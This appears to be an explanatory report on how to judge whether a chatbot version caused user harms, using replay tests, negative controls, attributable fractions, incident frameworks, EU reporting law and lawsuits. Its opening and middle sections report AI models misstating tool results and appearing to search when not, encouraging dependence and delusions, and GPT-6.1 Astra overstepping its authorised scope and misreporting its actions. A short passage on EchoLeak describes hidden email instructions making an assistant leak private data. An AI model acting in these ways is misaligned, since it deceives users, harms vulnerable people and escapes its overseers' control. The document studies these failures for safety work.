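OpenAI has used replays to forecast how new models will behave. Williams and colleagues took conversations with one GPT-5 model, cut each off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, first in the replayed replies and later in real ones. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

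| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2 conversations | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, the replay reproduced nearly the whole rise using old conversations, which is good evidence that the model caused it. In the second row, the replay predicted a slight fall, but the real rate rose about 2.5-fold. Users may have started to write about different things, GPT-5.4's own earlier replies may have steered conversations towards dependence, or the test setup may have differed from ChatGPT.

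Williams and colleagues separated some of these explanations by also replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own time in use. If the test setup matched ChatGPT, the replayed rate should have matched the real one. The setup accounted for most of each of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest error across the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. An analyst should therefore rerun the old version too, instead of comparing new replies from the new version with stored replies from the old one. A flaw in the setup may then affect both versions and partly cancel out.

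Replays predicted large changes better than small ones. When a real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replays got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. Over all 20 categories, though, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level, partly because many rates barely changed.

Outsiders can replay public conversations if they have access to both model versions, which they do not for HH and GG. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

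Coding agents are harder to replay because they act on files and networks. Running a suspect version on live systems could cause the harm under investigation. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. Another model, told to pick the real record from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

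### Conversations that would have gone differently

A replay changes one reply, but in real use the person would have answered that reply, and the conversation might have gone differently. A person's fortieth message to GG follows 39 exchanges with GG, so HH's reply to it shows how HH would continue GG's conversation. It doesn't show how the conversation would have gone with HH from the start.

A small difference between versions in single replies can therefore become a larger difference in crises. If the old version encourages a false belief in 2 per cent of replies and the new one in 3 per cent, the replay test gives a ratio of 1.5. If a crisis follows only when three replies in a row encourage the belief, and each does so independently, the ratio for crises is 1.5³, or about 3.4. But users might push back after the first such reply, which could make the ratio for crises lower than 1.5.

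In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring for rates of misbehavior per reply, but it is weaker evidence about illnesses that develop over weeks, because the grader judged only the last reply in each conversation.

The same problem makes the four cells harder to interpret. In the invented example, later messages multiplied the rate of harmful replies by 1.6, but the new version may have caused some of that change by encouraging people to confide in it. Treating the whole factor as an outside influence would then understate the version's effect. The analyst can repeat the test using only the first message of each conversation, because no reply in that conversation could have influenced it. Earlier conversations and saved memories could still have done so, so first messages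 from new users would be better.

### Did newer GPT models lose their empathy?

Many users who protested the retirement of GPT-4o said its successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same scripted messages. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 ten-turn scenarios, including panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to a chatbot. Each model went through each scenario five times, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 replies.

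| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly. Newer models recognised crises more often but were more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. The largest differences came in the middle of certain conversations. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the panic attack scenario, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

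These results make a large loss of empathy less likely, but they don't show that users imagined the change. With averages near 9 out of 10, the scale leaves little room to register extra warmth. Keeman and Keeman had no human experts check the judge, and the first author's company owns the scoring tool. They also treated the 70 conversations per model as independent. Five runs of one script resemble each other, so the p-values overstate the evidence for the differences in safety.

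The comparison also leaves out much of what ChatGPT users experienced. Keeman and Keeman used the API with a short system prompt and no tools, which preserves the differences between the models but excludes ChatGPT's prompt, memory and routing. ChatGPT users lost a whole configuration, and many had months of past conversations with it. The API's GPT-4o may not have been the version they were attached to, because OpenAI never published dated snapshots of later versions.

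### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing before release can stop a harmful version from reaching anyone. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled in late September. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account, which is based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to that account, the model was not always honest about what it had done, and it would continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

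Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its actions. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But it improved on laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope, so the same training may have made the model both less lazy and more likely to overstep its scope.

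For a release decision, comparing models on the same test has a clear advantage over counting incidents, because news coverage and the season cannot explain why one model does worse than another. But a test measures behavior, and since the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, no incident count can show how much harm that behavior would have caused.

If companies withhold models that fail pre-release tests, the harmful versions that reach users will mostly have faults the tests missed, as HH did. Those faults are left for incident studies to find, so even a company that tests carefully before release needs to monitor incidents afterwards.

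### Negative control outcomes

Once a version is in use, an analyst can look for bias by studying an outcome the version cannot have caused. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (Trang, Bazelier and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this in a case series or a self-controlled risk interval study. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure does not affect but that has the same sources of bias as the harm under study.

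Billing complaints could help show whether a surge of new users or press attention made people more likely to report all kinds of problems with a chatbot. Suppose reports of crises rise from 100 to 180 after a release, a ratio of 1.8, while billing complaints rise from 400 to 600, a ratio of 1.5. A new model is unlikely to have caused the rise in billing complaints, so something else probably increased reporting.

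Dividing 1.8 by 1.5 gives 1.2, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.91 to 1.58. But this corrects the estimate only if the bias is equally strong for both outcomes. Trang and colleagues warn that a negative control cannot be used to measure the size of the bias without such extra assumptions. News stories about chatbots and psychosis, for example, could easily double reports of crises without affecting billing complaints. Billing complaints would also be useless as a control if the company raised its prices on the day of the release.

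A good control must therefore resemble the harm in how people notice and record it. For a study of pancreatitis admissions after COVID-19 vaccination, Trang and colleagues suggest fractures as a control, because both conditions are severe and need urgent care, so crowded hospitals would affect both. For psychiatric crises, one candidate is the number of hospital notes that mention a chatbot in passing, such as a patient using one for homework. A rise in those notes would suggest that staff were asking about chatbots or recording the answers more often.

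The same harm can serve as a control if it is counted at a time when the exposure could not have caused it. Researchers have done this with febrile seizures 8 to 14 days after influenza vaccination, when the vaccine should no longer cause seizures but parents may still be unusually watchful. For a chatbot, researchers could count crises after the release date among people who had not yet opened the updated product. If those crises rose, the new version's replies could not have directly caused that increase.

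### Negative control exposures

A negative control exposure shares the biases of the suspected exposure but does not cause the harm. Trang and colleagues give the example of fluoroquinolones, antibiotics that may cause seizures. Doctors prescribe them for respiratory infections, which can themselves raise the risk of seizures. Macrolides treat the same infections and are not known to increase that risk. If seizures also appeared to rise after macrolides, the infections would be a likely explanation.

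In a staggered rollout, users who have not yet received the update can also serve as a test for bias. The analyst assigns them the first group's release date and runs the usual analysis as though they had switched. An apparent effect would suggest that news coverage, the season or some other event affected both groups. A comparison series uses the same users to correct for bias instead of testing for it.

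A company could make a cleaner control by giving a random group of users the old version under a new name. These users would get replies from the same configuration as before, so any extra complaints would probably reflect what people expect from an update. This control would not account for people who choose to switch models because they are unwell. A better control for them would be a voluntary switch to another model that researchers already have good reason to think is equally safe.

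### The controls need to meet the design's assumptions too

Trang and colleagues stress that negative controls can violate the assumptions of a self-controlled study, just as the main exposure and outcome can. Billing complaints might violate several of these assumptions.

| Assumption | How billing complaints could violate it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The onset has a clear date | A customer notices a wrong charge weeks later | Use the date of the charge |
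| Events are rare or independent | One customer complains three times about one charge | Count the first complaint |
| Events do not affect later exposure | An angry customer moves to a plan with a different model | Start observation at the switch |
| Events do not end observation | The customer closes the account | Keep the planned end date |

The right date depends on which bias the analyst suspects. The date of the complaint is the right one for testing whether publicity makes people report more, even if the charge is older. Trang and colleagues likewise distinguish the onset of a control outcome from its detection.

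Self-controlled studies remove fixed differences between people, so the control only has to share the biases that change over time. A study of COVID-19 vaccines in Wales used hip fractures to detect changes in healthcare during the pandemic. Hip fractures would not help detect these changes in a study comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people on the same dates, because both groups would be at the same stage of the pandemic.

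A control that shows no change is only modestly reassuring. Two biases may have cancelled out, the control may not share the relevant bias, or the events may be too few to reveal it. If billing complaints went from 20 to 22, the ratio would be 1.1 with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 2.02, so a bias large enough to explain a doubling in crises could go undetected.

### Checking many versions and many harms

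A company that checks 20 updates a year for ten kinds of harm runs 200 tests, one for each combination of update and harm. If no update is harmful and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the company can expect about ten false alarms. Suppose instead that ten of the 200 combinations are harmful and each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The company can then expect about eight correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so more than half of its alarms will be wrong.

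The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Dai and colleagues used it when they tested topics on the ChatGPT forum for long-term trends. In the study by Keeman and Keeman, which compared seven scores, it would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.007. The differences in crisis detection (p = 0.001) and advice safety (p < 0.001) would still pass, but the difference in reliability (p = 0.016) would not.

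With 200 tests, the threshold falls to 0.00025. False alarms become very rare, but a test that had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect now has about a 20 per cent chance, so the company would miss about eight of the ten harmful combinations. A better approach is to apply a strict threshold to a broad search and then test the promising signals on new incidents. The company can also use replay tests to name one or two harms in advance for each update, and allot most of the permitted false-alarm rate to those.

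Searches for unknown kinds of misbehavior also need a limit on missed problems. Williams and colleagues allowed a 5 per cent chance of missing any of up to ten new types in about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times. Under these assumptions, they could rule out new types that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, but not rarer faults, which could still be lethal.

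### Watching incidents as they arrive

Repeating an ordinary significance test as incidents arrive also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With a 5 per cent threshold and equally spaced checks, that chance is about 14 per cent after five checks and 25 per cent after 20.

Sequential tests, like those Dai and colleagues ran on forum posts, avoid this problem. Consider a random rollout with equal use of two versions. If the new version is harmless, each incident has a one in two chance of occurring under it. If it doubles the rate, the chance is two in three. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each incident:

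- After an incident under the new version, multiply the score by (2/3) ÷ (1/2) = 4/3.
- After an incident under the old version, multiply it by (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3.

The score is the probability of the observed incidents if the new version doubles the incident rate, divided by their probability if the version is harmless. If the version is harmless, an alarm set at a score of 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever going off.

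With 21 incidents under the new version and nine under the old one, the score is about 11, so monitoring continues, even though this split would already be significant in a single ordinary test. With 22 against eight, the score is about 22, which triggers the alarm. If the new version doubles the rate, triggering the alarm takes about 55 incidents on average.

The guarantee covers only random variation. If outside events produce a lasting excess under the new version, collecting more data makes a false alarm more likely. This is a small concern in a random rollout, unless people report the new version's incidents more readily. In a before-and-after comparison, it can easily be the largest concern.

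### Calibrating the result with many controls

A company can estimate how much bias its method usually produces by running the same analysis on many negative controls. Drug-safety researchers call this empirical calibration. If the method were unbiased, the ratios for the controls would differ from 1 only by chance.

Suppose that 30 control outcomes give ratios whose logarithms average 0.15, equivalent to a ratio of 1.16. After the analyst subtracts random variation, they have a standard deviation of 0.20. The suspected harm has a ratio of 1.50, whose logarithm is 0.405, with a standard error of 0.15. Calibration subtracts the average bias and adds its variability to the uncertainty:

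calibrated logarithm = 0.405 − 0.15 = 0.255

calibrated standard error = √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25

| | Relative incidence | 95 per cent interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 1.50 | 1.12 to 2.01 | 0.007 |
| After calibration | 1.29 | 0.79 to 2.11 | 0.31 |

The method produces errors of this size often enough that the original result is no longer convincing evidence of harm. More incidents would reduce the standard error of 0.15 but not the 0.20 from bias, while a random rollout could reduce both.

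Calibration assumes that the bias affecting the suspected harm is typical of the bias affecting the controls. Past updates that changed only the product's appearance would be better controls than dates without an update, especially if the company announced them as prominently as a new model. Dates without an update are plentiful, but they lack the launch events, headlines and influx of curious users that come with a release, so they would probably make the method look more reliable than it is around a release.

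## From a raised rate to the cause of one incident

Even a convincing relative incidence doesn't show whether a version caused one particular person's crisis. Epidemiologists usually start from the attributable fraction, the share of incidents in exposed time that exceeds what the unexposed rate predicts. If RR is the relative incidence (the letters stand for relative risk), the fraction is

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

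For the four-day faulty update in the case series example, RR was 2.15, which gives an excess fraction of 1.15 ÷ 2.15, or about 54 per cent. Hospitals recorded 16 crises in those four days, 8.6 more than the 7.4 expected at the unexposed rate. The ends of the 95 per cent interval, 1.27 and 3.65, give fractions of 21 and 73 per cent, or roughly 3 to 12 of the 16 crises.

The calculation does not identify any of the 16 people as an excess case. Any bias in the relative incidence also biases the fraction. If a public holiday explains why people used the chatbot more on those days, the better estimate of RR is 1.44. The fraction then falls to about 30 per cent, and its interval includes zero.

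### Crises that would have happened later anyway

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes two meanings of "attributable." An excess case is one that would not have happened by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one to which the exposure contributed, even if it only made the illness come sooner. Excess cases are a subset of etiologic cases, and the attributable fraction estimates only the share of cases that are excess cases.

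They imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, with 24 cases of leukemia in 20 years where 18 would have occurred without the exposure. The radiation may have given six men leukemia and had no effect on the others, in which case it caused a quarter of the cases. Or it may have brought every man's leukemia forward by five years, so that six cases that would have occurred after the study period fell within it. In that case it contributed to all 24. The counts are the same either way, so a larger study would not show which explanation is right.

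The figures for the faulty update also fit two very different accounts:

| | Update adds crises | Update brings crises forward |
|---|---|---|
| Crises in the 4 exposed days | 16 | 16 |
| Crises in the 4 days after the rollback | 7.4 | 0 |
| Crises in the other 52 days | 96.6 | 104 |
| Extra crises over the whole 60 days | 8.6 | 0 |
| Exposed crises to which the update contributed | 8.6 | 16 |

In the right-hand column, crises normally occur twice a day, and the update brings those due over the next eight days forward into the first four. Both columns have 16 exposed and 104 unexposed crises, so both give a relative incidence of 2.15 and an attributable fraction of 54 per cent. But in the right-hand column the update contributed to every exposed crisis, although without it each person would still have had a crisis no more than four days later.

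Daily counts would help tell these accounts apart, because a gap after the rollback suggests that crises came early. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that they didn't, because the update could also have hastened crises due later in the month, which would fill the gap.

According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the outcome would have happened later or not at all. Under this definition, the probability of causation is the chance that the exposure contributed to a randomly chosen exposed case, and the attributable fraction is a lower bound on that probability.

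The bound can be very far from the truth. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early because of the exposure, and that person's twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survives. With one death in each group, the relative risk is 1 and the fraction is zero, even though the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed.

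Confounding can invalidate the bound by pushing the estimated fraction above the true probability. Greenland and Robins add that a fraction calculated from rates, rather than from the proportion of people affected by a given date, is a lower bound only under certain models of how the harm arises. The two calculations give nearly the same result when a harm is rare over the period studied, as psychiatric crises usually are.

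Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the time lost. In the right-hand column, the loss averages two days per person. This figure would help a company judge how serious the fault was, because an update that makes 16 crises happen two days earlier does less damage than one that causes 16 new crises.

### The doubling rule

In a civil case, the person suing usually has to show that causation is more likely than not. A relative incidence of 2 gives an attributable fraction of exactly one half, so some courts have asked whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, writes the bound as

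probability of causation ≥ 1 − 1/RR

The excess fraction, (rate ratio − 1) / rate ratio, is 33 per cent for a ratio of 1.5, 67 per cent for a ratio of 3 and 95 per cent for a ratio of 20. A ratio above 2 is therefore enough to conclude that the model version "more likely than not" caused the incident, provided that the study is sound and the person is typical of the people in it. A ratio above 2 isn't necessary, because at a ratio of 1.5 the true probability that the version caused the incident could be anywhere from 33 to 100 per cent.

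American judges have disagreed about the rule. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 decision, *Cook v. United States*, about swine flu vaccine and Guillain–Barré syndrome. The court held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, it was more than 50 per cent likely to have caused a case "of that latency period". The latency condition works like a risk window, because the ratio for one stretch of days is little evidence about an illness that began in another. In 1999 an appeals court rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in the Three Mile Island litigation.

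In a 2004 ruling on silicone breast implants, also quoted by Schachtman Law, a federal court in California treated a ratio above 2 as necessary for drawing conclusions about one person from population studies. This is defensible if those studies are the only evidence, because a ratio of 1.5, for example, shows only that the probability of causation is at least 33 per cent, which doesn't establish that it is above 50. But the court also said that a ratio of 2.0 implies a 50 per cent probability, when it implies at least 50 per cent. Greenland and Robins warn that using the excess fraction in this way is biased against the person suing.

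South Korea's Supreme Court went further in a case about smoking and lung cancer. It held that when a disease has many causes, a raised risk in the population does not establish what caused one patient's illness if other risk factors might have been involved. Broadbent replies that this would be right only if the law required certainty. Psychiatric crises also have many causes, so AI companies could make the court's argument, and Broadbent's reply would still apply.

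A strict threshold gives odd results for a group. All 16 people in the example would win at a ratio of 2.15 and lose at 1.9, although the excess would fall only from 8.6 cases to 7.6. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposal to pay everyone the attributable fraction of full compensation, which would be 54 per cent each at a ratio of 2.15. They object that if the exposure brought forward every case, everyone has a claim to the full amount.

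The estimate of 2.15 is also too uncertain to support a verdict. If all values of the ratio were equally plausible beforehand (on a logarithmic scale), the chance that the true value was below 2 would be about 39 per cent, before allowing for any bias.

### People with different susceptibility

An average ratio can hide large differences between people. In this invented example, a version is harmful only to users with a history of mania:

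| Users | Crises expected under the old version | Crises under the new version | Ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of mania | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 60% |
| No such history | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Everyone | 12 | 18 | 1.5 | 33% |

Someone with a history of mania would fail the doubling test using the overall ratio but pass it using the ratio for similar people. Separate estimates for each group would be fairer, but they need far more than 18 cases.

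Vulnerability can also weaken a claim. Suppose most users have one crisis per million users each week, and those with a history of mania have ten. If a version doubles both rates, the fraction is 50 per cent for everyone. If it instead adds one crisis per million to both, the fraction is still 50 per cent for most users but only 1 in 11, or 9 per cent, for the vulnerable group. A lawyer who argues that a man's history made him an easy victim assumes something closer to doubling, while one who argues that he would have fallen ill anyway assumes something closer to addition. Estimating the relative incidence in each group would help to decide between these assumptions.

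Several causes can each be necessary for the same crisis. A man's crisis might have required his history of mania, three nights without sleep and a conversation with a flattering chatbot, so that removing any one of them would have prevented it. Attributable fractions for different causes can therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, as Greenland and Robins show for smoking and asbestos. They treat how to divide payment between two responsible parties as a legal question, which we can't settle with the data.

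### What evidence about the person adds

The 54 per cent applies to an exposed crisis chosen at random, when investigators know nothing else about it. Broadbent stresses that such a figure doesn't override other evidence and that courts must weigh them together.

| Evidence | Strengthens the case against the version | Weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Replies encouraged the belief or act that led to the harm | The person ignored the replies or hardly used the chatbot |
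| Timing | The belief first appeared after the switch | A doctor recorded it before the switch |
| Version log | The suspected version wrote the decisive replies | Another version wrote them |
| Replay | The old version rarely gives such replies to the same messages | The old version gives them just as often |
| Other causes | No other recent change in the person's life | A change that would explain the crisis without the chatbot |

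Suppose 60 per cent of the crises to which the update contributed have a transcript in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion, and 15 per cent of the other exposed crises do. Finding such a transcript multiplies the odds that the update contributed by 60 ÷ 15 = 4, which raises a starting probability of 54 per cent to 82 per cent. Finding a complete transcript with no endorsement lowers the same starting probability to 35 per cent.

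The 15 per cent is the difficult figure to establish. A transcript full of flattery is weak evidence if the version flattered nearly everyone, even though it looks damning to a jury. Investigators should compare it with conversations from users of the same version who stayed well. People who sue are also not a random sample, because families with the most disturbing transcripts are probably the most likely to find a lawyer.

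A replay can estimate how much the version mattered to one reply. If the decisive message draws a harmful reply in 40 of 100 runs of the new version and 10 of 100 runs of the old one, the attributable fraction for that message is (40 − 10) ÷ 40, or 75 per cent. But if the old version had been in service that day, the chance of a harmless reply would have been 90 per cent. The attributable fraction is lower than 90 per cent because it subtracts the cases where the old version would have given a harmful reply and the new one a harmless reply.

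The reply must also have influenced the person. If there is only an even chance that it did, the probability that the version contributed through that reply falls from 90 to 45 per cent. Showing that influence requires other evidence, such as a message in which the person describes acting on the advice, or a relative's account of what happened next.

Some harms are easier to trace. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. In such a case, the transcript can show what schedule the chatbot gave, and pharmacy records or blood tests may show whether the patient followed it. Investigators would still have to consider whether she could have had a fatal seizure on her usual dose.

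*Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* takes a stricter approach, in which experts try to explain an individual's illness only after good population studies have shown that the exposure can cause it. This is sensible for an illness with many causes and no visible mechanism, but it would be too strict when a coding agent's log contains the command that deleted a customer's files.

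### A framework for incidents involving AI agents

Ezell and colleagues propose a way to investigate single incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and code editors. They adapt it from methods that aviation and other safety-critical fields use to trace an accident back through a chain of causes. Their framework sorts the possible causes into three groups.

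System factors are faults in how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and the code that passes information between the model and its tools. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is one of their examples. Contextual factors are specific to a task, such as an unclear request, excessive access to a user's computer or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. The term describes visible behavior and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

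Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The surrounding code failed to filter the email (a system factor), and an attacker could place the email in the inbox (a contextual factor). The model either mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or recognised them and complied anyway. Public information doesn't show which happened. The model's written reasoning might, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer.

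The most useful parts of their proposal for investigating a suspected version are those that let someone rerun the incident. They want each report to state the exact model and system version and settings such as the random seed, and they want developers to keep logs longer when an incident needs further investigation. In severe cases, investigators might also get access to the model itself in its original runtime environment.

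The framework produces hypotheses and lists the records that could test them, but it does not assign probabilities. Finding a fault in the new version doesn't show that the fault made a difference. If an agent deleted files because its user had given it access to everything, the previous version might have done the same. Only a rerun with that version would show how often it would have deleted them.

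### Reporting a causal link under the EU AI Act

European law requires companies to report some incidents before anyone can prove what caused them. The AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers those that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to, including death and serious harm to a person's health.

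"Reasonable likelihood" appears to be a lower standard than "more likely than not", and meeting it triggers a report, not a finding of liability. A relative incidence of 1.5 could plausibly meet it. But the deadline will often pass before a study is possible. If a company learned of a crisis on the last day of the four-day update, its report would be due before most of the comparison period after the rollback had passed. Early reports will therefore have to rely on transcripts and logs. On the Commission's draft form, a company gives the likely cause at first and the definitive root cause in the final report.

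The European Commission issued its draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), the guidance clarifies definitions and gives practical examples. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and legislators have postponed the main rules for those. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to report will probably have little effect before those dates. For a general chatbot, the separate rules on general-purpose models are more likely to matter. Ezell and colleagues describe a draft code of practice under those rules, in which developers of the riskiest models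 would report the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is narrower. Its "critical safety incidents" include injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. One user's psychiatric crisis would not normally qualify.

### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

In the United States, people who say a chatbot harmed them have mostly turned to the courts. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a product liability suit in San Francisco by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behavior and that this led to a suicide attempt. Carroll's report lists GPT-4o among its subjects.

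Other suits make similar claims about ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing OpenAI, announced three new cases in October 2026 accusing the company of negligence that resulted in the death of a 15-year-old and in mental health harms. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's suit over her daughter's death as part of "mounting litigation". As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether GPT-4o caused a user's injury.

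The name GPT-4o covered several versions, including GG and HH, so naming GPT-4o in a lawsuit does not identify a single version. Lawyers would need OpenAI's internal log to prove which version wrote the replies, and they could ask the court to order the company to hand it over.

A claim about a chatbot's design may not require proof that the previous version would have avoided the harm, because that version may have had the same defect. The claim can instead compare the chatbot with a safer one that the company could have built. For example, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

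Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether a product can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it harmed this person). Population studies mainly address the general question. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, describes epidemiology as evaluating whether an exposure is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs in a population. No published study has yet compared rates of psychiatric crises between versions of GPT-4o, so neither side in a lawsuit can cite a relative incidence for any of them.

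If a sound study found that HH doubled the rate of crises, that finding would support the claims of people who fell ill during those few days, and each person's transcripts could strengthen or weaken their claim. It would give much less support to a claim from someone harmed in June.
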